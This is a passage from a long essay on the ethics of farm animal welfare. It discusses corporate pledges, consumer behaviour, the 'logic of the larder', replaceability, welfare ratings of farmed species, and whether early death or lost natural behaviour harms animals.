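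Companies have done better on the cheaper parts of the pledge. Average compliance on stocking density in Britain rose from 38 to 68 per cent in a year, and eight of the twelve largest food retailers now limit stocking density for their fresh chicken to 30 kilograms per square metre. Nando's had reached 92 per cent compliance on density when it left the pledge, according to Foodservice Footprint's *chick n mix*. Companies have also made more progress on egg pledges than on those for chicken meat. Those in Compassion in World Farming's yearly survey of cage-free promises now get an average of 79 per cent of their eggs from cage-free hens, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*.

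Voluntary reform can also work on breeds, as it has in the Netherlands. After pressure from campaigners, Dutch supermarkets introduced their own standards from 2012 and now sell only slower-growing chicken. Because the big chains changed together, none of them could easily undercut the rest with cheap conventional meat. The standard covers fresh meat in supermarkets, so Dutch farmers can still raise fast-growing birds for other buyers. Norway plans to go further and stop using fast-growing breeds altogether by 2027, according to Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens*.

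### What people say, vote for and buy

Most people tell pollsters that they care about farm animals. Government research found that 85 per cent of British adults agree there is a moral duty to safeguard animal welfare, according to The Ecologist's *KFC has chickened out on welfare promises*. Crónica's *Igualdad Animal. Comisión Europea* (2026), which is based on a campaign group's account, reports that 89 per cent of Europeans oppose keeping farm animals in cages. People don't have to pay anything to give these answers, and few would say that they don't mind cruelty.

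Votes are better evidence because they can change the law and raise prices. Large majorities in California and Massachusetts supported specific rules on space for animals. But in 2022 nearly 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming over 25 years, which would also have applied to imports. People seem more willing to ban a particular kind of cage than to change most of the meat they eat.

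People's purchases match their stated views much less closely. More than 90 per cent of British chickens come from intensive farms, according to The Ecologist. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 75 per cent of American adults said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals, although nearly all American livestock live on factory farms. Some of the gap is probably wishful thinking, and some comes from poor information. About half the eggs that Germans eat are in baked goods, sauces, restaurant meals and similar products, and makers of processed foods don't have to say whether the hens lived in cages, according to Heute's *Wozu EU-Tierschutzreform, wenn es Ausnahmen geben soll?*. In 2025 Britain's National Farmers' Union opposed a government plan to label meat by production method, saying it might confuse shoppers and burden farms.

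Someone can also sincerely vote for a ban and still buy the cheaper product. A shopper who pays more for pork from uncrated sows changes the lives of very few pigs, while a voter who supports a ban accepts the same extra cost for a change that covers every farm supplying the state. The vote can therefore be a better guide to what that person wants for pigs, and the purchase can be a better guide to how much they will pay when most others don't.

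Passing a welfare law does not guarantee that farmers follow it. Most pigs in the EU still have docked tails, for example, despite the ban on routine docking. The European Commission acknowledges in its Livestock Strategy that governments must enforce existing welfare law better (The Brussels Times, *The EU's Livestock Strategy*). Inspectors can easily see a cage, but to prove that docking was routine they have to show that the farmer did not first try to improve the pens. Cage bans are therefore easier to enforce, and they have made more progress than rules about how animals grow, feel or behave.

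## Whether these lives are worth living, and whether more of them is better

Most farm animals would not exist if nobody ate them, and some people see this as a reason to eat them. If the animals' lives are good on balance, farming benefits them, and more farming benefits more animals. Someone who accepts this argument can admit that many farm animals are lame, hungry or crowded and still welcome their growing numbers.

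### The logic of the larder

The British essayist Leslie Stephen gave the best-known version in 1896. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, because there would be no pigs if nobody ate pork. He thought the pig benefited overall, despite its early death. The argument behind his remark has three premises.

1. Farm animals exist because people buy meat, milk and eggs.
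2. Their lives contain more good than bad.
3. An animal benefits from coming into existence with such a life.
4. So people who buy these products benefit farm animals.

Buying meat probably leads farmers to raise more animals. One shopper rarely makes a difference, because farms and shops deal in bulk, but Podgorski explains in *The Diner's Defence* why the small chances add up. If one chicken purchase in ten thousand prompts farmers to raise ten thousand more birds, each purchase adds one bird on average. The true figure is a little lower, because when one person buys less, the price falls slightly and others buy more. In a draft of *Compassion, by the Pound*, the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated that giving up a pound of chicken cuts total chicken consumption by 0.76 pounds, and giving up a pound of beef cuts total beef consumption by 0.68 pounds (reproduced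 in Tomasik 2009, *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*).

Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, criticized the argument that eating meat benefits animals because they would not otherwise exist. He called it "the logic of the larder" in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914) and pointed out that slave-breeders had used it too. It would also let parents treat their children almost any way they liked, and let cannibals claim credit for breeding their victims. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, thinks defenders of the argument need some difference between humans and animals to block Salt's examples, and that one large enough to do this would probably justify eating meat on its own.

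Salt also doubted that anyone benefits from coming into existence. He wrote that a person who is already alive can be glad of it, but that arguing from the standpoint of someone who never existed is nonsense. He imagined a pig telling a philosopher, "You first determined to kill and devour me," and adding that the philosopher found a moral reason afterwards. Robison-Greene (2022), in *Meat Replacements and the Logic of the Larder*, adds that people rarely go into livestock farming to give animals a chance at life. A poor motive doesn't make the argument false, but it leaves farmers with little reason to check whether the animals' lives are good.

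The American economist Robin Hanson made the fullest modern case for the argument in *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral* (2002). He points out that the animal in the shop is already dead and that farmers will kill the animals they now have whatever anyone buys, so a shopper can only affect how many they breed next. He argues that people who buy less meat spend the money on other food, so asparagus farms replace pig farms and little land returns to the wild. The choice is therefore between pigs that live for a while and asparagus. Hanson judges that most farm animals have lives worth living, because they would rather live than die and don't want to kill themselves. He suggests that doubters visit a farm.

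*Life on farms may be worse than death*, a reply published on the blog Overcoming Bias, accepts the general logic but rejects this evidence. It argues that most farm animals can't weigh up whether to go on living, and lack the knowledge and tools to end their lives. Evolution would also have given them a strong drive to stay alive however bad they felt, because dead animals can't reproduce. As with the old drives that Harari describes, an animal's struggle to escape death is little evidence of whether its life is pleasant.

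### Replacing one animal with another

Philosophers often discuss Stephen's remark together with the replaceability argument, but Stephen said that the pig itself gains. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, describes the replaceability argument as the claim that killing one animal is acceptable if another takes its place and has an equally pleasant life. The dead animal gains nothing from its successor, but according to the argument the world as a whole is no worse.

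Suppose a pasture has room for one steer at a time. Over 20 years, a farmer could let one steer live there to old age, or raise ten in turn and kill each at two. Either way, the pasture supports 20 years of steer life. On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains in total, so the two options are equally good if every year is equally pleasant and the killing is painless. On what Singer calls the prior existence view, only those who already exist, or will exist whatever we do, count. Killing the first steer at two deprives it of 18 good years, and the lives of later steers can't make up for that. Singer accepts that the total view could justify some meat-eating, and the English philosopher R. M. Hare suggested something similar in "Why I Am Only a Demi-Vegetarian".

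Singer gives three reasons not to rely on replaceability as a defence of meat. First, it can't justify factory farming, because he thinks the animals' lives there are more of a burden than a benefit to them. Second, if creating happy beings is good, perhaps we should replace most people with a much larger number of happy mice. Anyone who finds a reason to prefer people should then favour growing crops, which feed more people than livestock do except on land suited only to grazing. Third, if animals are replaceable, so are humans with the minds of infants, and it would be hard to object to a society that bred contented clones with infant minds for their organs.

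Despite this, he doesn't think the total view is easy to dismiss, because of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure her unborn child of a disability. Another woman conceives a child who will have the same disability, although she knows that a child conceived three months later would not. Both seem to do wrong. But the second woman's child has no grounds for complaint, because its life is worth living and it would not have existed if she had waited. If she still did wrong, the welfare of a child who never existed must matter somehow, which is a step towards the total view.

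Singer suggests that beings who want to go on living are not replaceable, because killing them thwarts that desire, while beings with no thought of the future might be. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live, new preferences created to replace it should be able to as well. Singer answers that satisfying an existing desire is good, but creating a desire in order to satisfy it need not be. For example, people don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He admits a problem with treating each new desire as something bad that satisfying it only cancels out. Everyone dies with some desires unmet, so this view implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

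### Rating farm animals' lives

Both arguments need the animals to have good lives, and the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, tried to turn this into a standard. Its *Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009) distinguished a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life. *Is a Life Worth Living a Concept Worth Having?* traces the idea to Stephen Clarke and Michael Reiss. The Council wanted every farm animal to have a life worth living, judged from the animal's own point of view, and a growing number to have a good one. It described a good life as one with a standard of living "substantially higher than any legal minimum" (quoted in Schaffer and Ray, 2015). The Council accepted that farming can't avoid all pain, and asked farmers to meet animals' needs and some of their wants. An animal's life could meet the Council's standard and still be short,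 since the Council's *Education, Communication and Knowledge Application in Relation to Farm Animal Welfare* says that its definition of welfare places no explicit moral value on a longer life.

The Council's levels don't show which animals reach them. Norwood assessed this for American farms in *Compassion by the Pound* (2011), the published version of the book he wrote with Lusk, by rating each kind of animal from −10 to 10. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, explains in *Why It's Better to Eat a Cow than a Hen* (Spirituality & Health, 2017) that a negative score means the animal would be better off dead. The table gives the ratings as Knutsson (2013) reproduces them.

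| Product | Animal raised for the product | Its breeding stock |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 6 | 8 |
| Milk | 4 | – |
| Pork, pasture with shelter | 4 | 4 |
| Chicken meat | 3 | −4 |
| Eggs, cage-free | 2 | 3 |
| Pork, standard | −2 | −7 |
| Pork, crate-free | −2 | −5 |
| Eggs, caged | −8 | 3 |
| Veal | −8 | – |

Norwood told Knutsson by email that the ratings were "little more than judgment calls". He used whole numbers because decimals would have suggested a precision he didn't have. He meant each score to be an average that included animals with unusually bad lives, but conceded that it might describe the typical animal instead. The hunger of broiler breeders bothered him a great deal, but counting them barely lowers the average for chicken meat. With 140 broilers rated 3 for each breeding hen rated −4, the average is 2.95.

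Others agree with Norwood about which animals fare best and worst. Podgorski thinks that the life of a hen in a bare cage "does not seem remotely worth living" and that beef cattle are the most likely to have lives worth living. He cites the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who judges that cattle do have such lives. The evidence on suckler cows and their calves also fits this view.

People disagree most about broilers, which matter most because there are so many of them. Norwood told readers of his draft that broilers "have a life worth living" despite bad legs and cramped barns. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, finds the ratings "far too optimistic". The broiler's score of 3 is five points above a standard pig's, which is hard to reconcile with how many fast-growing birds struggle to walk. But no measurement of gait or skin sores could show where zero lies, the point above which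 a life is worth living.

### Brief agony and long comfort

Most of the disagreement about broilers concerns how much weight to give brief, extreme pain. Norwood said slaughter had little or no effect on his scores because it happens once and ends quickly. He had visited many slaughterhouses and thought they handled it rather well. He had never been impressed with transport, but he gave it little weight for the same reason. Tomasik replies that he would not want to live 45 mildly pleasant days if they ended in slaughter, probably not even with electrical stunning, and certainly not if the stunning failed.

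Broilers live for only a month or two, so slaughter is very frequent relative to the time they live. Knutsson asked Norwood whether a bird that could survive slaughter and start again as a chick, ten times over, should get a lower score for its long life than a single broiler gets. Norwood answered that he had allowed for the birds' short lives, but couldn't say by how much.

Rough arithmetic shows how far apart the two positions are. A broiler is awake for about 714 hours. Suppose that each hour rates 1, except for one terrible hour of catching, shackling and slaughter. Norwood's scale stops at −10, so that hour can cancel at most ten pleasant hours, and the life comes out far above zero. To cancel the whole life, the hour would have to rate −713. Tomasik's choice implies a rating of that order, which is far below the minimum on Norwood's scale.

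The same problem arises with pain during a broiler's life. The Welfare Footprint Institute puts disabling pain at about 50 hours for a conventional broiler. If the other 664 waking hours all rated 1, the life would be good on balance unless an hour of disabling pain was more than about 13 times as bad as an ordinary hour was good. Many people would accept a ratio of 13, and some would accept 100. The Institute ranks four intensities of pain but doesn't specify how much worse one is than another, so its estimates can't settle which ratio is right, and they also leave out pleasure.

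People can say what they would give up to avoid suffering, but their answers change with circumstances. Someone in agony may give up almost anything to make it stop, and a month later may remember it as a bad afternoon. Chickens can't tell us their trade-offs at either time. The argument that farmed chickens live comfortably therefore rests largely on their having food, water, warmth and protection from predators. The argument against rests on the harms they face, and both sides have to guess how these compare with the benefits.

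### Multiplying numbers by welfare

The total view turns these ratings into a sum:

total welfare = animals per year × days each animal lives × average welfare per day

If 75 billion broilers a year live for 42 days each, they live 3.15 trillion bird-days in total. Their total welfare is +315 billion if welfare averages 0.1 per bird-day, and −315 billion if it averages −0.1. Raising 10 per cent more birds at the same average adds 31.5 billion in the first case and subtracts 31.5 billion in the second. Whether the growth is good therefore depends on whether average welfare is positive or negative, which can't be determined from the number of birds alone.

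MacAskill's essay shows how easily total welfare can switch between positive and negative. It gives the animal-years in an average American's yearly diet, including 3.3 years of broiler life and one year of laying-hen life. It also gives average ratings from Norwood that differ from those in the book, with broilers at 1 and both pigs and caged hens at −5. The table multiplies these animal-years by each set of ratings, leaving out turkeys and assuming that all hens live in cages.

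| Animal | Animal-years in the diet | Total with the book's ratings | Total with MacAskill's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 3.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Laying hens | 1 | −8.0 | −5.0 |
| Pigs | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beef cattle | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dairy cows | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 2.2 | −2.0 |

The diet adds slightly to the world's welfare under the book's ratings and subtracts about as much under MacAskill's. Giving breeding and slaughter pigs equal weight would produce an average of −4.5, close to MacAskill's figure for pigs, but the same method doesn't produce his figures for broilers or hens.

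Tomasik also asks whether the ratings describe an average day or a whole life. By his count, a beef animal lives for 402 days, almost ten times as long as a broiler, yet it rates only twice as high. If the scores described whole lives, we would have to multiply the book's ratings by the number of animals eaten, including 28.5 broilers, and the diet's total would be about 79 instead of 2.2. All of this also treats a day of a hen's life as equal to a day of a cow's, which some people would dispute.

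Laying hens count for more in these totals than slaughter figures suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that 10 billion broilers and 7 to 10 billion laying hens are alive at any one time. Far fewer hens than broilers die each year, but hens collectively spend almost as much time on farms. Moving to cage-free eggs raises a hen's score by ten points on the book's ratings, so with this many hens it improves the total more than almost any other change.

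### Slower growth and the number of birds

Switching to slower-growing broilers is a hard case for the total view, because it helps each bird and can also increase the number of birds. Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* summarises a study that modelled farms in the United States and Germany with two fast-growing and two slower-growing breeds. The researchers assumed that people would eat the same amount of chicken. In one scenario, farmers kept slaughter weights the same for both kinds of bird, as Danish farmers have done. In the other, they chose the weight that earned the most.

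In the American case, with chicken sold as cuts, the switch raised the number of birds by 48 per cent and the total time birds spent on farms by 69 per cent. Each bird lived only about 14 per cent longer but supplied about a third less of the meat the model counted. This suggests that farmers killed the birds at a lower weight, and slower-growing breeds also have less breast meat. Excruciating pain fell by 91 per cent and disabling pain by 75 per cent.

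Faunalytics appears to mean the pain of each bird. If so, the larger number of birds offsets some of the improvement. With 48 per cent more birds, each with a quarter of the disabling pain, total disabling pain is 37 per cent of what it was (1.48 × 0.25). If the figures already cover all the birds, the improvement is larger. The table uses the less favourable, per-bird reading. Its middle column comes from the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimate for birds that reach the same weight at 56 days.

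| Conventional chicken = 100 | Slower-growing, same weight | Slower-growing, American cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 148 |
| Time spent on farms | 133 | 169 |
| Disabling pain, all birds | 34 | 37 |

Even in the American case, disabling pain falls by almost two-thirds. But the birds spend so much more time on farms that the total view could still count against the reform, depending on what the rest of their time is like. For each conventional broiler with 50 hours of disabling pain and 664 other waking hours, the American switch removes about 31 hours of disabling pain and adds about 524 other hours. If the added hours are pleasant, both changes improve the total. If they are unpleasant, the total gets worse only when they are on average more than about a seventeenth as bad as an hour of disabling pain. With the same slaughter weight, the threshold is about an eighth.

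This is a real possibility for a bird in a barn with wet litter. But the study also left out pleasures such as foraging and perching, as well as the hunger of parent flocks. Slower-growing systems need fewer parents for the same number of chicks, according to Faunalytics' *Chicken Welfare Versus Emissions*, so including the parent flocks would probably favour the reform. The researchers expected a net benefit.

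The assumption that people would eat as much chicken at a higher price also affects the result. If they ate less, there would be fewer birds. Someone who thinks broilers' lives are bad would count this as a further benefit, and someone who accepts the logic of the larder would have to count it as a loss.

### Objections that grant good lives

The larder argument holds that buying meat is good because it increases the number of happy animals. Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan made three objections to it in 2005, and only the first depends on bad farm conditions. Many farm animals probably don't have lives worth living. Others, such as grazing cattle, take up land where a significant number of wild animals would otherwise live. Even if neither were true, the money and land spent on meat could bring far more animals into existence in other ways, such as by funding a sanctuary for small, contented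 animals.

Their last objection works against anyone who wants as much animal welfare as possible, because it shows that meat is a poor way to reach that goal. It has less force against Hanson, who only compares meat with vegetables and never claims that meat is the best use of the money. But a shopper who says he eats bacon for the pigs' sake would have to explain why he does nothing else for them.

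The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that creating an animal does not benefit it, because if it had never existed, there would be nobody whose life could have gone worse. Heikkinen finds this hard to accept because it also implies that creating an animal that lives in constant agony does not harm it. Most people think it would have been better for such an animal never to exist. If existing can be worse for an animal than never existing, it is hard to see why it can't also be better.

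Heikkinen adds that defenders of meat need only the weaker claim that an animal has no complaint about coming into existence if its life is no worse than not existing. Višak could accept this, and it may be enough to defend eating meat. But it gives up Stephen's point, because a pig with no grounds for complaint has not necessarily received a favour.

*The Logic of the Larder* (2019), a chapter of the book *Duty and the Beast*, proposes a related principle: bringing something about is morally good only if failing to do so would be bad for someone. If nobody raises a happy pig, nobody is worse off, so under this principle raising one isn't morally good. The principle would rule out the theory of population ethics that supports the larder argument. Parfit's example is a problem for it, though. If the second woman doesn't wait, the child she has is not worse off than it could have been, so the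 principle seems to imply that waiting would not have been morally good.

### Podgorski's defence of the diner

Abelard Podgorski defends eating meat on the grounds that farmers and diners have different choices. He rejects most of the usual defences. He grants that animals have the same moral status as humans, that death harms them as much as it harms us, and that buying meat leads farmers to breed and kill more of them. He also denies that one animal's happiness can make up for another's death.

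He first shows why the larder argument can't excuse farmers. He imagines a culture in which parents love their first two children, then have more because they enjoy abusing them, and kill them when they are old enough to fight back. The abuse is rare enough that the extra children are glad to be alive. They would not exist without the practice, but it is still wrong. Once a child is born, each beating makes its life worse, and its existence doesn't depend on the beating. A farmer is in the same position, since the farmer could breed a pig and then give it more room or let it live.

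A diner can't choose a better life for a particular pig. If she buys pork, a farmer breeds another pig and treats it badly, and if she doesn't, that pig never exists. Podgorski compares her to a customer who learns from an infallible oracle that buying a chocolate bar will lead to the birth of a boy named Theodore. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski thinks that buying the chocolate isn't wrong, but that it would be if Theodore were going to exist anyway and the purchase made his life worse.

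Heikkinen points out that this second case fits milk production. Dairy cows live for several years after they first calve, so farmers respond to demand while the cows are alive by making them pregnant again. If it is wrong for diners to make existing animals worse off, buying milk could be worse than buying beef, which most defenders of moderate meat-eating would not expect.

Podgorski's defence depends on the animals having lives worth living, and he thinks existing farms mostly don't provide them. He advises anyone who accepts his argument to choose meat, preferably beef, from farms with better conditions than the most intensive ones. Even if he is right, his argument shows only that people who eat a pig do not wrong it. He still counts the treatment of farm animals over the past century among the "darkest blots in our shared moral history".

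### A repugnant conclusion for animal advocates

John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, describe consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best results, as the foundation of the effective animal advocacy movement, whose members want to do the most good they can for animals. The philosopher Vera Flocke argues that if doing the most good means producing the largest total of animal welfare, advocates ought to build more factory farms. Her argument, which draws on one of Parfit's, appears in *New article on the Repugnant Conclusion of Effective Animal Altruism*, a post about her paper.

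A million animals, each with a welfare of 8, have a total welfare of 8 million. Adding nine million animals with a welfare of 1, without affecting the first million, seems no worse, because nobody is worse off and the new lives are worth living. Evening out the ten million at 2 each then seems better, because the total rises from 17 million to 20 million and most of the animals gain. Repeating these steps leads to a billion animals with a welfare of 0.1 each and a total of 100 million. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant when he applied it to people. Applied to livestock, it would rank a huge number of animals in crowded barns, with lives barely worth living, above a small herd on good pasture.

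Clara, a commenter on the post, objected that the argument assumes animals in these farms have good lives. Flocke replied that the argument only requires that good lives be possible. Advocates would then have to find the conditions that produce the most total welfare, and she sees little evidence that hens in large cage-free barns have welfare below zero. Norwood's score of 2 for cage-free hens is consistent with her view, but it rests on one person's judgement.

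Her argument works as a challenge to maximising, and she offers it to help advocates examine their principles. But Matheny and Chan's last objection applies if it is used to predict what a maximiser would build. A charity that wanted the most total welfare would compare barns of hens with everything else it could fund, including habitats for small animals that cost less to keep, and there is no reason to expect a farm designed to produce cheap eggs to be the best option. Advocates can also avoid the conclusion by giving priority to preventing suffering, or by counting only animals that will exist anyway.

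### What to compare a farm life with

Norwood, Hanson and Podgorski all ask whether farm life is better than not existing, which is the lowest available standard. It is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to create an animal, and the result depends only on whether the animal's welfare is positive or negative. Beef cattle may well meet this standard, caged hens almost certainly don't, and the answer for broilers depends on how much weight one gives to pain.

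Others compare farm animals with wild ones. Norwood and Lusk argued in their draft that wild animals don't have a high level of well-being, because most face hunger and constant pursuit by predators. They thought human care was probably the only way a species could have more happiness than suffering. Hanson guesses that wild pigs have better days than farmed ones. Both could be right, because even if adult wild pigs have better days, many wild piglets die young.

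A farm life may be better than a wild one and still not be worth living. The comparison matters in practice only where farming displaces wild animals. Grain-fed cattle eat more than ten calories of feed for each calorie of meat they yield, according to the reply to Hanson, so eating beef turns more wild land into cropland than eating plants does. Hanson omits this when he imagines asparagus farms replacing pig farms. Whether displacing wild animals counts for or against eating beef depends on whether most wild lives are good.

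The lives of factory-farmed animals could also be compared with the lives they would have on a well-run farm. Norwood and Lusk note that people would still have to decide whether to feed livestock released into a reserve, protect them from wolves or limit their breeding. Since people control the animals' lives in any case, the relevant alternative to a bad farm is a better one. The abused children in Podgorski's example are glad to be alive, but that doesn't excuse their parents, who could have treated them well. By this standard, factory farms fail even if every animal on them has a life just worth living, because farmers could give them better lives using existing remedies.

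## Thriving as a full life: lifespan, natural behaviour and control

A life can contain more pleasure than pain without being a thriving life. In his essay "Death" (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets his few remaining needs, so he is free from care and may enjoy his days more than most people do. Nagel expected nearly everyone to think that something terrible had happened to the man.

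Many philosophers explain this reaction by separating feeling well from doing well. Hedonists hold that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering. Perfectionists hold that a good life also involves using the important capacities of one's species, whether or not this brings pleasure. Farm data can't settle this dispute because, as Palmer and Sandøe (2011) point out in *Animal ethics*, every assessment of welfare already rests on assumptions about what matters.

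Thriving may require more than a surplus of pleasure. The three main candidates are a reasonably long life, the chance to do what the animal is disposed to do, and some control over its own life, including security against whatever has power over it. A hedonist can value all three as causes of pleasure. The harder cases are animals that lack one of them and don't seem to mind.

### How much of their lives farm animals get

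The table uses the slaughter ages and natural lifespans given earlier. The last column converts each species' slaughter age to the proportional age in an 80-year human life.

| Animal | Usual age at death | Share of potential life | Same share of 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler | 6 weeks | 1 to 2% | 1 to 2 years |
| Pig raised for meat | 6 months | 2.5 to 5% | 2 to 4 years |
| Beef animal fattened on grain | 12 to 22 months | 5 to 9% | 4 to 7 years |
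| Breeding sow | 2 to 3 years | 10 to 30% | 8 to 24 years |
| Dairy cow | 5 to 6 years | 25 to 30% | 20 to 24 years |
| Suckler cow | 8 to 10 years | 40 to 50% | 32 to 40 years |

The last column compares only lengths of time, not maturity. A pig at six months is close to puberty, so its development is more like that of a young teenager than a toddler.

Farmers protect their animals from predators and hunger, the main reasons most wild animals die young. A well-kept pig could live for ten years or more if its owner let it.

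### Whether a painless early death harms an animal

Many philosophers accept the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad for someone to the extent that it makes their life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. On this view, a death can be bad even if it is painless and the one who dies never feared it.

In *The Case Against Meat* (2016), the philosopher Ben Bramble assumes the best conditions a farm could offer, with green space, good food, company and a painless death during sleep. He argues that the animals would still be much better off living to old age on the same farm. The usual reply is that cows have no plans or projects for death to interrupt. Bramble answers that future pleasures can make living longer good for a cow even if she never looks forward to them.

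He thinks a pleasure that merely repeats earlier ones adds nothing to the value of a whole life, so a cow who could only go on chewing the same grass would lose nothing by dying. But he thinks animals have many new pleasures ahead of them. His example is a dog called Gertie, who meets new dogs and explores new parts of the park. Cows might form new relationships, notice their field changing with the seasons, or watch their calves grow up. In *Does the meat industry harm animals?*, a shorter version of the argument published by Oxford University Press, he suspects that people who see no harm in animals' early death imagine the animals' future pleasures as "just more of the same."

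The restriction to new pleasures is hard to accept. A dog that loves the same walk every morning seems to gain something from another year of walks. The restriction also oddly implies that a bird in a bare factory farm barn, which soon runs out of new pleasures, would lose almost nothing by dying at six weeks. If repeated pleasures also count, early death harms animals more than Bramble claims, provided their remaining days would have been good.

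The size of the loss also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Justice Everywhere's *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?* discusses Annie, a cow on a humane farm who went to slaughter this morning. Her farmer could have kept her in comfort until old age, but was never likely to. If the realistic alternative was slaughter next week, she lost only a week of life by dying this morning. By the same reasoning, though, a murder would hardly harm a victim whom a second killer was about to kill. To judge whether Annie's life went well, it is more useful to compare it with the life her owner could have given her.

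That comparison is awkward for fast-growing broilers, whose hearts and legs begin to fail soon after the normal slaughter age. Another month of life could be bad for such a bird, so killing it at six weeks may deprive it of little. A bird with healthier genes would lose more by dying then, but it would be a different bird. Early death therefore does the least harm to the animals whose bodies breeders have changed the most.

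### Weak ties to the future

Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, accepts that death deprives animals of future good but thinks that this matters less when an animal has weak psychological ties to its future. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he proposed that the strength of one's present interest in going on living depends on both. Roughly:

interest in living on = good the future would hold × strength of psychological ties to that future

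The ties consist of memories, intentions, lasting desires and a continuing character. Suppose they range from 0 to 1, and that a two-year-old steer has ties of 0.1 to the 18 good years ahead of it. Its interest in living on is equivalent to 1.8 years. A person of 20 with 60 good years ahead and ties of 0.8 has an interest equivalent to 48 years. The steer's loss is small next to the person's, but it is still equivalent to almost as many years as the steer has lived.

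McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, uses "benign carnivorism" to mean raising animals humanely and killing them painlessly for food. According to a passage quoted in *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, he concludes that the animals' interest in living still outweighs the human interest in eating them. The animal loses years of life so that people can have a somewhat tastier meal, and even if that loss is heavily discounted, it can be larger than the human gain.

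Elizabeth Harman, in *The moral significance of animal pain and animal death* (2011), rejects the discount. She argues that McMahan's account is one of four failed ways to defend the common belief that causing animals intense pain is seriously wrong but killing them painlessly is not. One worry about any such discount is that it seems to apply to future pain as well. Suppose a vet could operate on a young horse now, causing it a week of pain, to prevent two months of agony five years from now. With ties of 0.1, the two months would count for less than the week, and the operation would seem to be against the horse's interests. A defender of the discount can reply that the horse will still be there in five years, with interests that count in full, whereas an animal killed today will have none. This reply justifies the operation, but it means that the discount applies only when someone ends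 the animal's life.

David Velleman, another American philosopher, goes further in *Well-Being and Time*, arguing that the value of a life is more than the sum of its good and bad moments. A politician who spends years out of favour and then wins high office may have a better life than one who spends the same years out of favour and then wins the lottery, even if both are equally happy at every moment. The later events give the earlier hardship its meaning. He therefore distinguishes how well off people are at a given moment from how well their lives go as a whole.

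He also thinks that nothing can be good for a creature unless the creature can care about it. Dorf on Law's *What is Harm?* (2009) explains that this is because a good that could never engage a creature would be alien to it. Improbable Research (2015) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's summary of Velleman's view of cows, which is that they cannot conceive of themselves as existing through time, so their deaths are not bad for them. A cow can enjoy an afternoon, but on Velleman's view such moments don't add up to a life that could go better or worse.

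If a cow's good moments can't add up, as Velleman argues, her bad ones can't either, and ten years of misery would be no worse for her than one. The claim that most beef cattle have lives worth living would also be meaningless, because it requires weighing their good days against their bad ones. Someone who uses this argument to defend painless slaughter therefore can't also claim that farming gives animals lives that are good on balance.

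Both accounts also have to address the case of human infants, who have no plans and probably no idea of themselves as existing over time. In Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, the English philosopher Christopher Belshaw holds that a sudden, painless death isn't bad for animals. But most people think an infant's death is bad for the infant, and *Contingent Existence* takes this as evidence that a future can matter to someone who doesn't yet desire it.

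How strongly farm animals are tied to their past and future is partly an empirical question. Weaned calves search for their mothers for days, and pigs react worse to a barren pen if they have lived in a better one. In *The importance of end of life welfare*, Browning and Veit cite similar frustration in animals whose conditions get worse as a possible sign that the order of events matters to them, even if they don't see their lives as a story. In *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle*, Story argues that death harms cattle because of their social lives. Together, this makes it implausible that pigs and cattle have no ties to their past and future. There is less such research on chickens, and a six-week-old chick has had little time to form ties.

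### What an animal is disposed to do

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that justice requires giving each animal a real opportunity to live the life characteristic of its kind. She calls these opportunities capabilities and sets out this account in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023). Her list of capabilities includes life, bodily health, bodily integrity, use of the senses, emotional attachment, company, play and control over one's surroundings. What each requires depends on the species. Story notes, for example, that she thinks social animals are entitled to opportunities to form relationships.

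On Nussbaum's view, each capability has a threshold, and having more of one doesn't make up for falling below the threshold on another. A sow in a crate has food, warmth and veterinary care, but can't turn around, join other sows or build a nest. Enough comfort could outweigh these losses on the total view, but not on Nussbaum's.

Christine Korsgaard, also an American philosopher, starts from the animal's own point of view. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that things can be important only if they are important to some creature. Water is good for a plant in that it keeps the plant working. An animal also experiences its condition as pleasant or painful, and finds things around it attractive or frightening, so how it fares matters to the animal itself. On her account, an animal's good is functioning well in a way that it experiences as good.

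The two accounts usually agree about farms, but they can disagree about an animal that lacks a capacity without missing it. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens’ Challenge*, give the example of a neutered cat. A perfectionist can say that the cat has lost something important even if it never notices. On a view like Korsgaard's, the question is whether anything is worse from the cat's point of view.

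Natural behaviour can also harm animals. Hens peck each other's feathers and sometimes kill each other, and sows fight. Sandøe and colleagues cite reviews that found lower death rates in enriched cages than in cage-free barns, although cage-free hens can also perch, nest and dustbathe. Nussbaum doesn't think everything an animal naturally does is worth protecting. She describes a zoo that gives its tiger a heavy ball on a rope so it can use its hunting abilities without killing a gazelle.

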